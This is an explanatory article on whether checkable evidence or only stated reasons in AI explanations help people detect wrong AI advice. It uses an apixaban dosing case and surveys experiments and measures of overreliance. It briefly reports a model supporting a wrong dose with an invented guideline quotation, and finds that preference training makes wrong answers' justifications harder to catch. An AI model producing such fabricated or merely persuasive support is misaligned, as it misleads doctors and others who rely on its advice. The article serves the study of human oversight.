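# Checkable Evidence and Stated Reasons in AI Explanations: Which Help People Catch Wrong Advice

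## What is the difference between explanations with checkable evidence and explanations that only give reasons?

In research on AI advice, an explanation is any material an AI system supplies with an answer to help a person understand or judge it. It can be a paragraph of reasoning, some highlighted words, a quotation with a link or a list of earlier cases. The field of explainable AI developed around systems that each did one narrow task, and its explanations typically scored how much each input had influenced the output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed the usual form of explanation. They rarely give an answer alone, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out, and the supporting details they add can be wrong along with the answer.

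Explanations fall into two classes for a person deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. An evidence-bearing explanation contains material that bears on whether the answer is right and that the user can check without taking the model's word. A rationale-only explanation states why the model gave its answer, or why the answer is right, and offers nothing further to check. Kim and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of reason, since an account of why Ulm is Einstein's birthplace need not describe how a model came to output "Ulm". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. Even a perfectly faithful rationale can leave the user with nothing to check. The difference between evidence-bearing and rationale-only explanations should matter most when the answer is wrong, because a user with nothing to check can only go by how convincing the reasons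 sound.

### One dose and five explanations

A case in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026), an article on legal liability, illustrates the difference. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The patient's serum creatinine, a blood value that rises as kidney function declines, is 1.7 mg/dL. A doctor asks the hospital's language model for a dose of apixaban, which prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding. The model extracts the age, weight and creatinine correctly and advises 5 mg twice daily.

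The advice is wrong. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, most patients with this condition take 5 mg twice daily, but the dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for anyone with at least two of three characteristics: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient has all three. Xu's patient is a composite, not a real case, but mistakes of this type do occur. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations from language models for patients with kidney impairment.

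Suppose the doctor does not remember the dosing rule, and the model could attach any one of these explanations to its claim that 5 mg is safe:

- A written reason: the standard dose is 5 mg twice daily, the patient does not meet the criteria for a lower one, and so the standard dose is safe.
- Highlighted input features: the words "atrial fibrillation" and "age 82" light up in the patient's record as the entries that most influenced the output. Researchers call this feature attribution.
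- A passage from the drug label: the three criteria, with a link to the FDA document.
- Similar past patients: four hospital records of people over 80 with atrial fibrillation, each with weight, creatinine, dose and what happened over the following year.
- A counterfactual, meaning a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output: with a creatinine of 2.6 mg/dL, the model would have advised 2.5 mg.

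The advice depends on a false claim, that the patient does not meet the criteria. The written reason includes this claim but gives the doctor no way to discover that it is false. With the label passage, the doctor can compare three thresholds with three numbers in the record and see in a few seconds that the advice is wrong.

The passage meets a three-part test that the written reason fails, and an explanation that fails any one part loses its value. First, the material must bear on whether the answer is right (relevance). The same label's section on crushing tablets into apple juice is authentic and easy to open, but it fails because it would read the same whatever the right dose was. Second, the user must be able to reach the material and understand it with the time and knowledge they have (access). The right passage would fail if it were locked in a database that the doctor could not enter.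 Third, the material's truth must not depend on trusting the model (independence). If the model typed the passage from memory with no link, the doctor would have no independent evidence that the label contains it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set a stricter version of the relevance and independence conditions. In their model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error however the language model answers. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser compares one of them, picked at random, with fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements, one check catches a single conflict 5% of the time, and ten checks, each picked at random from all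 20, catch it about 40% of the time. A question that only asks the model to clarify something adds no evidence, though it may help the organiser choose what to check next. Few explanations in practice come with a known probability like 1/J, so the three-part test is less strict. The material must be able to expose an error, but nobody has to know how often it will.

Here is how the five explanations of the apixaban dose fare.

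| Explanation | Relevance | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | The claims bear on the dose | There is nothing behind the claims to open | None |
| Highlighted features | The marks bear on the model, hardly on the dose | The doctor can read the record | The record is independent, the marks are not |
| Label passage | Direct | Good, given the link | Full, once the doctor opens the document |
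| Similar past patients | Weak to moderate | Good, if the doctor can open the records | The records are independent, their selection is not |
| Counterfactual | It bears on the model only | The doctor would have to rerun the model | None without a rerun |

The past patients are weak but checkable evidence. One 84-year-old who took 5 mg for a year without bleeding is poor support for giving another the same dose, and four such patients are not much better, especially since the model picked them. Hospital records also reflect the doses doctors chose, so if doctors at that hospital often overlook the weight criterion, the records will contain the same mistake.

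Whether highlighting helps someone check an answer depends on what that person knows. If the 82, 58 kg and 1.7 had been highlighted, a pharmacist who knew the rule by heart would have seen the error at once. The evidence would have come from the record and the pharmacist's memory, and the highlights would only have shown where to look. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) define verification as working out whether a proposed answer is correct, as distinct from producing one, and say that it requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a solution. They also treat it as a matter of degree, so there is a wide range of cases between the two classes.

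Even the label passage can refute advice more conclusively than it can support it. For this patient, it shows that the advice is wrong. For a patient who met only one criterion, it would support 5 mg without showing that 5 mg is safe, because the FDA label elsewhere halves the dose for people who also take certain drugs, such as the antifungal ketoconazole, and rules out apixaban for anyone with active pathological bleeding. Fok and Weld describe a similar asymmetry in a maze puzzle where an AI system draws a proposed route to the exit. A route with no illegal step proves that an exit exists, but a route that runs through a wall proves only that this route is bad.

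### Cases on the border

A worked solution to a maths problem takes the form of a written reason, but a reader who knows algebra can check whether each line follows without trusting the model. The solution is therefore checkable evidence for that reader, but only a stated reason for someone who cannot follow the algebra.

Some recent systems try to give written reasons this property. *TRUE* (2026) rewrites an explanation as a series of executable steps, leaving out the intermediate values and the final answer. A separate executor then runs the steps without seeing the original problem, and *TRUE* counts the explanation as trustworthy if the executor recovers the correct answer. This makes the check partly independent, but a language model still interprets each step before arithmetic solvers and rule matchers carry it out. A user who does not yet know the correct answer also learns only that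 the steps lead to the proposed one, which could be true even if the explanation misread the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar gap for proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs exactly, because the theorem they verify may not match the informal claim someone wanted to prove.

A reader may be able to check some statements in an explanation but not the one that decides the verdict. The detector in *VeriSpoof* (2026) judges whether a speech recording is genuine or contains synthetic speech, and it explains its verdict with statements in fixed fields, each of which can be checked without the model. Anyone with the recording can check the statements about bandwidth, noise level or clipping by measuring the sound wave. But the verdict follows from another field, which lists the stretches of synthetic speech, and checking that field requires labelled stretches.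 Such labels exist for a research dataset. A forensic examiner with an unknown recording would presumably not have them, and so could confirm the statements about sound quality but would have to trust the list of synthetic stretches.

A checkable derivation also does not guarantee that anyone will check it properly. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning chains, users had the most trouble detecting omitted steps.

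Quotations look like evidence even when the reader has no way to check them. In Xu's scenario, the model supports its dose by quoting guideline language that does not exist, and the doctor can't tell the invented quotation from a real one just by reading it. If the quotation has a working link to its source, the doctor can open the document and find that the sentence is missing, which is a reason to doubt the advice. A quotation without a link is only more text from the model, so it counts as a written reason rather than checkable evidence.

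*EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) predicts medical outcomes from patient records and supports each factor in a prediction with a verbatim quotation and a citation to the clinical note it came from. The language model may misquote the record even when the record is in its input, so a string-matching program compares every quotation with the cited note and flags mismatches. In the paper's example, which predicts attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), one factor includes an attribution score of +0.3614, a sentence of reasoning about family history, and a quotation about ADHD in the child's father, brother and sister.

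The clinician can check the quotation, but judging the sentence of reasoning takes outside medical knowledge, and the score describes only how the predictor weighed the entry. String matching cannot show what the system left out, and a clinician will not read the full record to find out, because records in the ADHD dataset average about 108,000 tokens (word fragments).

Counterfactuals can mislead in a subtler way. Suppose the doctor reruns the model with a creatinine of 2.6 and gets 2.5 mg, which matches the explanation. The doctor has independently verified a fact about the model but has learned nothing about apixaban. The counterfactual can help expose the error only if the doctor also has the label. Under the label, this patient's age and weight already call for the lower dose, so creatinine makes no difference, and a model whose advice depends on it here is applying the wrong rule.

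Two examples of highlighted text from Fok and Weld show that an explanation's format does not determine whether it provides checkable evidence. In the first, an AI system is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so reading the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. In the second, the system is asked whether a film review is positive. It says yes and highlights the opening, where the special effects "wowed" the reviewer. The answer is wrong, because the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible.

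The user can see that the highlighted words are in the review without trusting anybody, but the words fail on relevance because a favourable review and an unfavourable one could both open with praise for the effects. The user can read the whole review, but that amounts to doing the task from scratch. Written rationales also differ in whether users can check them. In the authors' survey of earlier experiments, rationales for answers to questions about Wikipedia enable verification, while rationales for stock price predictions do not. Which class an explanation belongs to therefore depends on what the user could have found out from it on that task, whether the study calls it a "highlight", "rationale" or "citation".

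### The standard experiment and its measures

Most experiments on the subject follow one design, which Fok and Weld call AI-advised decision making. A participant sees a case, such as an exam question or a patient, along with an AI system's recommendation and, in some conditions, an explanation. The participant then makes the final decision. The researchers know the right answer and usually control how often the AI is wrong. The design resembles the older judge-advisor framework from research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025).

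The studies' designs differ, which affects what their results mean. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, and each person saw one type of explanation on eight problems. Kim and colleagues showed each of their 308 participants every combination of right or wrong answer, explanation or none, and clickable sources or none. They treat sources as separate from explanations but acknowledge that others might not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also separates them, placing two click-to-reveal evidence passages beside the model's explanation.

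Studies also differ in when participants see the AI's advice. In a concurrent design, they see it from the start. In a sequential design, they typically answer alone first and may then revise, so researchers can distinguish people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one from people who would have made the same mistake unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used sequential designs and 4 used concurrent ones, with some using both. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so there is less evidence on how experts behave.

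Each decision has four possible outcomes in any design, because the AI is either right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects its answer. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the user accepts, *b* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and *w* the share of all answers that are wrong.

| Measure | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | Share of wrong AI answers that the user rejects | 1 − *b* |
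| Overreliance | Accepting a wrong AI answer; as a rate, the share of wrong answers that the user accepts | *b* |
| False rejection | Rejecting a right AI answer; as a rate, the share of right answers that the user rejects | 1 − *a* |
| False trust | Among the answers that the user judges correct, the share that are wrong | *wb* / (*wb* + (1 − *w*)*a*) |
| Complementary performance | Person and AI together do better than either alone | Team accuracy exceeds both individual accuracies |

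Papers use other names for some of these measures. Palod and colleagues call the overreliance rate "misjudgment", and many authors call false rejection "under-reliance". The table omits ratings of how much people trust a system. Raees and Papangelis explain that these ratings cannot substitute for measuring reliance, because trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, reliance varies from case to case, and a person can rate a system highly and accept its mistakes.

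No single row is enough, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect error detection rate but also rejects all the correct advice. An explanation can also raise error detection merely by making people warier, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework from psychology, separates these two effects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it by treating the rate of accepting correct advice (*a*) as the hit rate and the rate of accepting incorrect advice (*b*) as the false alarm rate. Discrimination is *d′* = z(*a*) − z(*b*), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The criterion, *c*, measures the general leaning towards acceptance or rejection.

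A user who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a *d′* of 1.28 and leans towards acceptance. If the lean disappeared and *d′* stayed the same, error detection would rise from 50% to about 74% and false rejection from 10% to about 26%, but the user would be no better at telling good advice from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with the AI, the figures studies most often report, do not reveal such shifts.

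Complementary performance differs from error detection because it also depends on what people do after they reject an answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI system is right. The system is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, one person solves 80% of the problems and the other solves 50%. Each accepts the system's right answers and attempts the rest unaided. The stronger person gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right and the weaker gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, a difference of 27 points even though both detect every error.

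### Why the share of wrong answers matters

In many of these experiments, half of the AI's answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues chose that proportion deliberately. They argue that when a model is nearly perfect, people who trust every answer are right most of the time, so every explanation appears to work whether or not anyone evaluates the output. Including many wrong answers makes differences between explanations visible, but some of the resulting percentages do not apply to a system that errs less often.

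The table shows results for the user who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, over 1,000 answers at different error rates. For comparison, it also includes a person who accepts every answer.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | False trust | Judgments that are correct | Correct judgments if the person accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
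| 50% | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 35.7% | 70% | 50% |
| 20% | 100 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 12.2% | 82% | 80% |
| 5% | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 2.8% | 88% | 95% |

The user behaves identically in every row, so false trust falls from about 36% to about 3% entirely because the mix of cases changes. A reader who compared two studies on that measure alone might wrongly credit the explanation with the improvement. This user's judgments are 20 points better than blind acceptance when half the answers are wrong, but 7 points worse when 5% are wrong, because the user then rejects 95 good answers to catch 25 bad ones.

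The user's caution is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong dose does more than 3.8 times as much harm as needlessly rejecting a right one (95 divided by 25). Complementary performance is harder to reach. The user accepts 855 right answers and rejects 120 answers, so to beat the AI's 950 right answers they would have to get at least 96 of those 120 cases right themselves.

False trust can be compared across studies by setting it against the error rate, *w*. A user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and so accepts both equally often, has false trust equal to *w*. In odds, false trust is *w*/(1 − *w*) multiplied by *b*/*a*, and only *b*/*a* describes the user. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw an answer with no explanation accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, for a false trust of 47.3%. Guessing would have given 50%. If only 5% of the answers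 had been wrong, the same acceptance rates would have given a false trust of about 4.5%, even though participants would have been just as poor at telling right from wrong.

This arithmetic holds *a* and *b* fixed while *w* changes, but in practice they may change too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of those images on average. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses became less common and false alarms more common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it also appears in radiology and airport baggage screening.

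The images in those experiments were not AI recommendations, so applying the results to AI errors is an inference. It is a plausible one, because people who catch half the errors when half the answers are wrong would probably catch fewer when only one answer in twenty is wrong. Suppose their detection rate fell to 25% while they still accepted 90% of right answers. They would then accept 37 or 38 of the 50 wrong answers in every thousand, instead of 25, but false trust would rise only from 2.8% to 4.2%.

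## Why might checkable evidence help where reasons do not?

A person who receives only an answer from an AI system can accept it, or ignore it and solve the problem alone. Accepting every answer makes the person's decisions as accurate as the AI's, and ignoring every answer leaves them as accurate as the person would be alone. To do better than either, the person must be able to tell which answers are right with less effort than solving every problem would take. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the person do this.

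When an explanation lets users check each answer quickly, they can keep the answers that pass and work only on the ones that fail. The final answers then include those the AI got right plus some that the user corrected. This can help even when the AI is less accurate than the user. When an explanation doesn't help with checking, users still tend to trust the AI more, whether or not it is right, so they accept more of its answers. Accuracy then rises if the AI is more accurate than the user and falls if it is less accurate.

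Fok and Weld use this argument to make sense of a confusing literature. In one group of experiments, the AI was far better at the task than people were. People who saw its explanations did better than people working alone, but never better than the AI. They could have achieved that by following the AI's advice more often, without judging whether it was right.

### Slow to solve, quick to check

The argument borrows an idea from computer science, where some problems take very long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. With 20 points there are 3²⁰ possible colourings, about 3.5 billion. The problem is NP-complete, a class for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. But if the network has 40 links, checking a proposed colouring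 takes at most 40 comparisons. Computer scientists call a colouring that works a certificate.

A route drawn through a maze works the same way. Finding a way out may mean exploring every dead end, but checking a drawn route takes only as long as following it. The analogy to NP-complete problems is loose, because computers can solve ordinary mazes quickly. The theory requires that checking be easier for a person than solving, and even partly reducing the effort may be enough. Fok and Weld expect that a route covering 90% of the way to the exit would still help.

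Checkable evidence can often prove that an answer is right but not that it is wrong, although the second would be more useful for catching wrong advice. A valid colouring proves that three colours are enough, but a faulty one leaves the question open. Similarly, if the AI says that a maze has an exit, a legal route confirms it. If the route runs through a wall, the user knows that the explanation is wrong but not whether the answer is, and so only has a reason to search for an exit. If the AI says that there is no exit, it has no route to draw.

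A small change to the puzzle removes most of the benefit. Suppose a maze has three exits and the user must decide which has the shortest route from the start. The AI recommends exit B and draws a 34-step route to it. The user can confirm that the route is legal but learns almost nothing about whether A or C is closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing only this route would not help the user and AI together do better than either alone, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would.

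They tested neither conjecture, and the more hopeful one has a gap. A legal 34-step route proves that exit B is at most 34 steps away, but a shorter route may exist, and the same is true of the other exits. If the AI draws a 40-step route to A but misses a 30-step one, all three drawings are consistent with the wrong answer. The user would have to search for shorter routes or trust the AI that none exist. Many practical questions, such as which of several treatments is best, also require comparing options.

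### What makes an answer demonstrable

Psychologists who study human groups described the same property decades earlier and called it demonstrability. *A theory of collective induction* (Laughlin, 1989) places group tasks on a continuum from "intellective" tasks, such as maths problems, which have a demonstrably correct answer, to "judgmental" tasks, such as aesthetic choices, where a group can only aim for consensus. A group can demonstrate a correct answer if four conditions hold, and each has a counterpart in AI advice.

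| Condition for a human group | What an AI adviser and its user would need | In the apixaban case |
|---|---|---|
| The members agree on a verbal or quantitative system | The same terms, units and standard for a right answer | Both use the FDA criteria and measure creatinine in mg/dL |
| There is enough information to reach the solution within that system | A case and an explanation that together settle the answer | The patient's three values, the three thresholds and the label's other restrictions |
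| Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct answer | A user who can judge the answer without being able to produce it | A doctor who has forgotten the rule but can compare numbers |
| Members with the correct answer have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it | Evidence in a form the user can follow, and a user with the time and will to follow it | A link that opens at the right passage during the consultation |

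In Laughlin's version of the last condition, the member who knows the answer must be motivated. With an AI adviser, the user may lack motivation. Members of human groups can lack it too. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (University of Kansas, 2022) quotes the business scholar Nate Meikle, who points out that a group member may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer.

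Laughlin also proposes that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer members need to support it for the group to adopt it. Psychologists say "truth wins" when one correct member is enough. Laughlin tested how groups combine their members' views with a card game in which four people tried to discover a hidden rule, such as "even diamonds or odd spades". They started with one card that fitted the rule. On each trial, every member wrote down a hypothesis, the group agreed on one, and then they played a card to see whether it fitted too.

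A single card can refute a hypothesis in this game. If a diamond does not fit, the rule cannot be "diamonds". But no number of cards can prove a surviving hypothesis right, because other rules fit the same cards. Laughlin compared 20 models of group choice on 200 groups. In the best-fitting model, a correct hypothesis prevailed if at least two members proposed it, but one was not enough.

This is the reverse of the maze, where checking can confirm an answer but not refute it. Evidence that can refute an answer is more useful against wrong advice, and groups seem to use it better. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working separately. The groups did as well as the best individuals at rejecting hypotheses that the cards had ruled out, but only as well as the second-best individuals at recognising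 correct ones.

An AI adviser and its user form a group of two, and pairs do poorly in some of this research. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), groups of three, four or five people cracked a code in fewer trials than pairs did, and in fewer than the best of the same number of individuals. According to Scientific American, the pairs did no better than two people working separately. Fok and Weld add that members of a human group can argue back and forth, while most AI explanations are a single message.

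The four conditions describe how a group member with the right answer convinces the others, but the danger with AI advice is that the adviser may be wrong. The conditions therefore protect the user only if a wrong answer cannot come with an equally good demonstration. This holds for a route through a maze, since nobody can draw a legal route out of a maze that has no exit, but not for stated reasons, since a language model can write a fluent reason for 5 mg of apixaban as easily as for 2.5 mg.

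### Faithful explanations and checkable ones

Much work in explainable AI aims at faithfulness, meaning that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld regard this as less important than verifiability for a single decision. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argues that people often reach an answer by intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning. The justification does not describe how they reached the answer, but a listener may still be able to check it. A language model could likewise output 2.5 mg because that dose often appears near "age 82" in its training text, and then attach the label passage. The explanation would be unfaithful, but the doctor could still use it to confirm the dose.

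An explanation can also be faithful but too complex to check. A linear model computes its output by adding up weighted inputs, so a printout of all its weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody can use it to check a decision if there are thousands of weights. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help users learn, over many decisions, what a system is good at, and can help developers find faults in it.

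An account of how a model reached its answer can sometimes expose an error. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, that should worry the doctor. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps:

- Plausible but wrong: the answer is wrong but the reason looks sensible, so the user notices nothing and accepts it. The film review that opened with praise for the special effects is an example. This failure leads to overreliance.
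- Right for the wrong reason: the reason is bad but the answer is right. The patient may have cancer even though the system looked at the wrong part of the scan. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the highlight makes a false rejection, and one who only becomes suspicious still has to read the scan from scratch.

In the apixaban case, the label passage helps the doctor avoid both traps because she can compare the dose itself with the criteria, without judging whether the model's reasoning was sensible.

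For some tasks, no explanation could settle the answer at the time of the decision. Nobody can verify that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld therefore object to grading people's reliance by how each case turns out, as the error detection rate does. If two loan applicants have identical files and the AI gives identical advice on both, but one repays and the other defaults, then accepting the advice counts as good judgment in the first case and overreliance in the second.

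One objection is that users should be judged by whether they relied on the AI when it was more likely than they were to be right. Someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when it happens to err. This objection is strongest for predictions about uncertain outcomes. It is weaker for a question like the apixaban dose, where the user could have found the error before acting on it.

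### How a persuasive reason can raise accuracy

A simple formula shows how error detection and false rejection combine into the accuracy of the team:

Team accuracy = *A*(1 − *f*) + *A*·*f*·*h* + (1 − *A*)·*d*·*h*

*A* is the AI's accuracy, *h* is the user's accuracy alone, *d* is the error detection rate and *f* is the false rejection rate. The three terms correspond to the three ways the user can end up with a right answer: accepting the AI's right answer, rejecting the AI's right answer but then finding it independently, or rejecting the AI's wrong answer and solving the problem. Fok and Weld's calculation for two people who detect every error is the special case in which *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.

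This example assumes an AI that is right 80% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time when working alone. All its inputs are invented, including the detection and rejection rates in the table.

| Explanation | *d* | *f* | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 cases | Right answers rejected, per 1,000 cases | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 80.4% |
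| Persuasive reason | 0.20 | 0.02 | 160 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 81.8% |
| Checkable evidence | 0.70 | 0.10 | 60 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 85.2% |

The persuasive reason raises accuracy even though the user catches fewer errors. It prevents 64 false rejections per thousand cases, about 26 of which would have ended in a wrong answer. It also makes the user miss 20 more errors, 12 of which the user would have corrected. The net gain is about 14 right answers. The reason would therefore look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy, or in one that tested for complementary performance, because all three teams beat both the AI alone and the user alone.

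The formula assumes that the user's chance of solving a case alone is *h* whether or not the AI got it right and whether or not the user rejected the answer. But cases that an AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. Suppose the user can solve only 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 65% of the others, which still averages 60%. The team with evidence then gets 82.8% right and the team with the persuasive reason 81.0%, so the gap shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.8.

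The assumption can also understate the value of evidence. A doctor who rejects 5 mg after reading the label has also learned that the right dose is 2.5 mg. If the user found the right answer after every rejection, the team with evidence would reach 94%. The assumption fails completely for yes-or-no questions, because rejecting one answer means choosing the other, which is right only when the rejected answer was wrong.

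Rearranging the formula shows that the team beats the AI alone when *d*/*f* exceeds *A*(1 − *h*)/((1 − *A*)*h*), which is 2.7 in this example. The user with evidence has a ratio of 7, well above the threshold. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the threshold would rise to 12.7. The same user with equally good evidence would then reach 93.3% accuracy, which is worse than the AI alone.

### The 29 results

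Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and AI working together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. The team did so in three cases, but so did teams in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

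| Fok and Weld's coding | Clear success | Success with or without the explanation | No success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not enable verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes among the 29 rows are exactly the five verifiable ones. If the successes were distributed at random, the chance of this match would be 1 in 118,755.

That figure is less impressive because Fok and Weld were coding published experiments and knew the results when they judged verifiability. They had also co-written the paper behind two of the three ambiguous rows. They treat verifiability as a spectrum, so where they drew the line was a matter of judgment.

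Written rationales show how much depends on that judgment. They appear in seven of the 29 rows, of which four are clear successes, two are failures and one is ambiguous. The theory can explain the split, since a rationale for a trivia answer may contain a fact the user can recognise, while a rationale for a stock price prediction cannot. But two of the four successes involved interactive rationales, where people could ask the model for more text. That text comes from the same model, so it is not independent evidence unless the user knows enough to judge it. Under the three-part test for the apixaban explanations, those two rows might not count as checkable evidence.

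The table also doesn't show whether the results depend on the explanation or the task. None of the 20 rows with feature importance, highlighted text or attribution maps is a clear success, but many of them involve predicting things such as income or reoffending. Four of the five successes involve answering questions, and the fifth involves solving mazes. Perhaps people do better with AI help on questions that have definite answers, whatever kind of explanation they get.

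Complementary performance is also an awkward measure for testing a theory about catching errors, because failure to achieve it may mean that the user had nothing to check, or that the AI was so accurate that hardly anyone could have improved on it. A fairer test would keep the task and the AI the same, vary only the explanation, and have independent people rate how checkable each explanation was before anyone saw the results. The three-exit maze would suit this test well.

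### Replies and later tests

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the theory. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every combination of inputs relates to the right answer. An explanation computed from the inputs and the model's output adds nothing for this person, just as a doctor who knew the label by heart would gain nothing from the passage. Explanations can therefore help only because real people don't use all the information available to them.

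Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. A warning that a model is often wrong gives no information about a particular patient's dose, but it may lead the doctor to recheck the record. They conclude that verifiability is the same as usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the truth.

They also re-analysed two experiments from the table of 29. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Compared with no explanation, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing two similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than 2 points.

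Nobody can verify an answer with random highlights, so the hotel result counts against the claim that explanations improve decisions only through verification. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim about complementary performance, because Fok and Weld had already recorded that experiment as a failure to achieve it. The random highlights may have made people read more carefully, or they may have made people defer more to the AI, as the invented persuasive reason did. Guo and colleagues report overall accuracy but not how often people rejected wrong answers, so we can't tell from their analysis which happened.

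*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures verifiability instead of leaving it to a coder's judgment. A rater judges whether an answer is correct, with or without the model's justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, by whether they are right and whether the rater could tell without the justification. They calculate the share of correct judgments with the justification in each group, and the score is the average of the four shares. A rater who accepts every answer gets 0.5, however accurate the model is.

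In the human study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. Each student made eight judgments of each kind, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152, too few to show that the justifications made the students less accurate. Language models that rated the answers without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justifications. The justifications mainly helped raters who could not judge the answers unaided.

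The study used language models as raters for its larger results, so those results are indirect evidence about people. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to give less verifiable justifications, and most of the decline was on wrong answers. Training a model towards responses that people prefer could make its justifications even less verifiable. For one small model on grade-school maths, raters were correct on 71.7% of the wrong answers that were hard to spot without a justification before this training, and on 60.2% after it.

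Zhu and colleagues found that changing the style of a justification, or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence, did not help raters. Results improved only when they added information from outside the original justification. For maths, they compared the justification with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions they used an external fact-check. This fits the theory that people need something to check, although an external fact-check nearly tells the rater whether the answer is right.

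## Do written reasons and reasoning traces help people notice wrong answers?

In most experiments, people accept more AI advice when it comes with a written reason, but they catch more of its errors in only a few. The main exception is an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, in which participants recovered from wrong advice far more often when a language model explained the answer choices. They could compare those explanations with the text of the question, which fits the theory that people need something to check, but the result has at least one other plausible explanation.

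### Exam problems that participants could not solve

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants could do little to check an answer. They took maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew the basics of these subjects but would rarely be able to solve such problems. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before its answer, supplied the answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 payment.

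The five groups of 25 saw different material:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, because the leading AI companies show users something like a summary instead of the trace itself
- the answer with an explanation arguing that it was right, which a separate model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments from V3 both for and against it

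The paper reports accuracy and recall (the share of right answers that participants accepted). Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of recall and the error detection rate. Error detection therefore equals twice the accuracy minus the recall, which for the answer-only group is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%. The paper also gives the share of wrong answers that each group accepted, which leads to slightly different error detection rates. The table shows both versions, and *d′* (the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) comes from the published acceptance rates.

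| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Errors detected, from recall and accuracy | Errors detected, from acceptance rates | False trust | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 46.7% | 45.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
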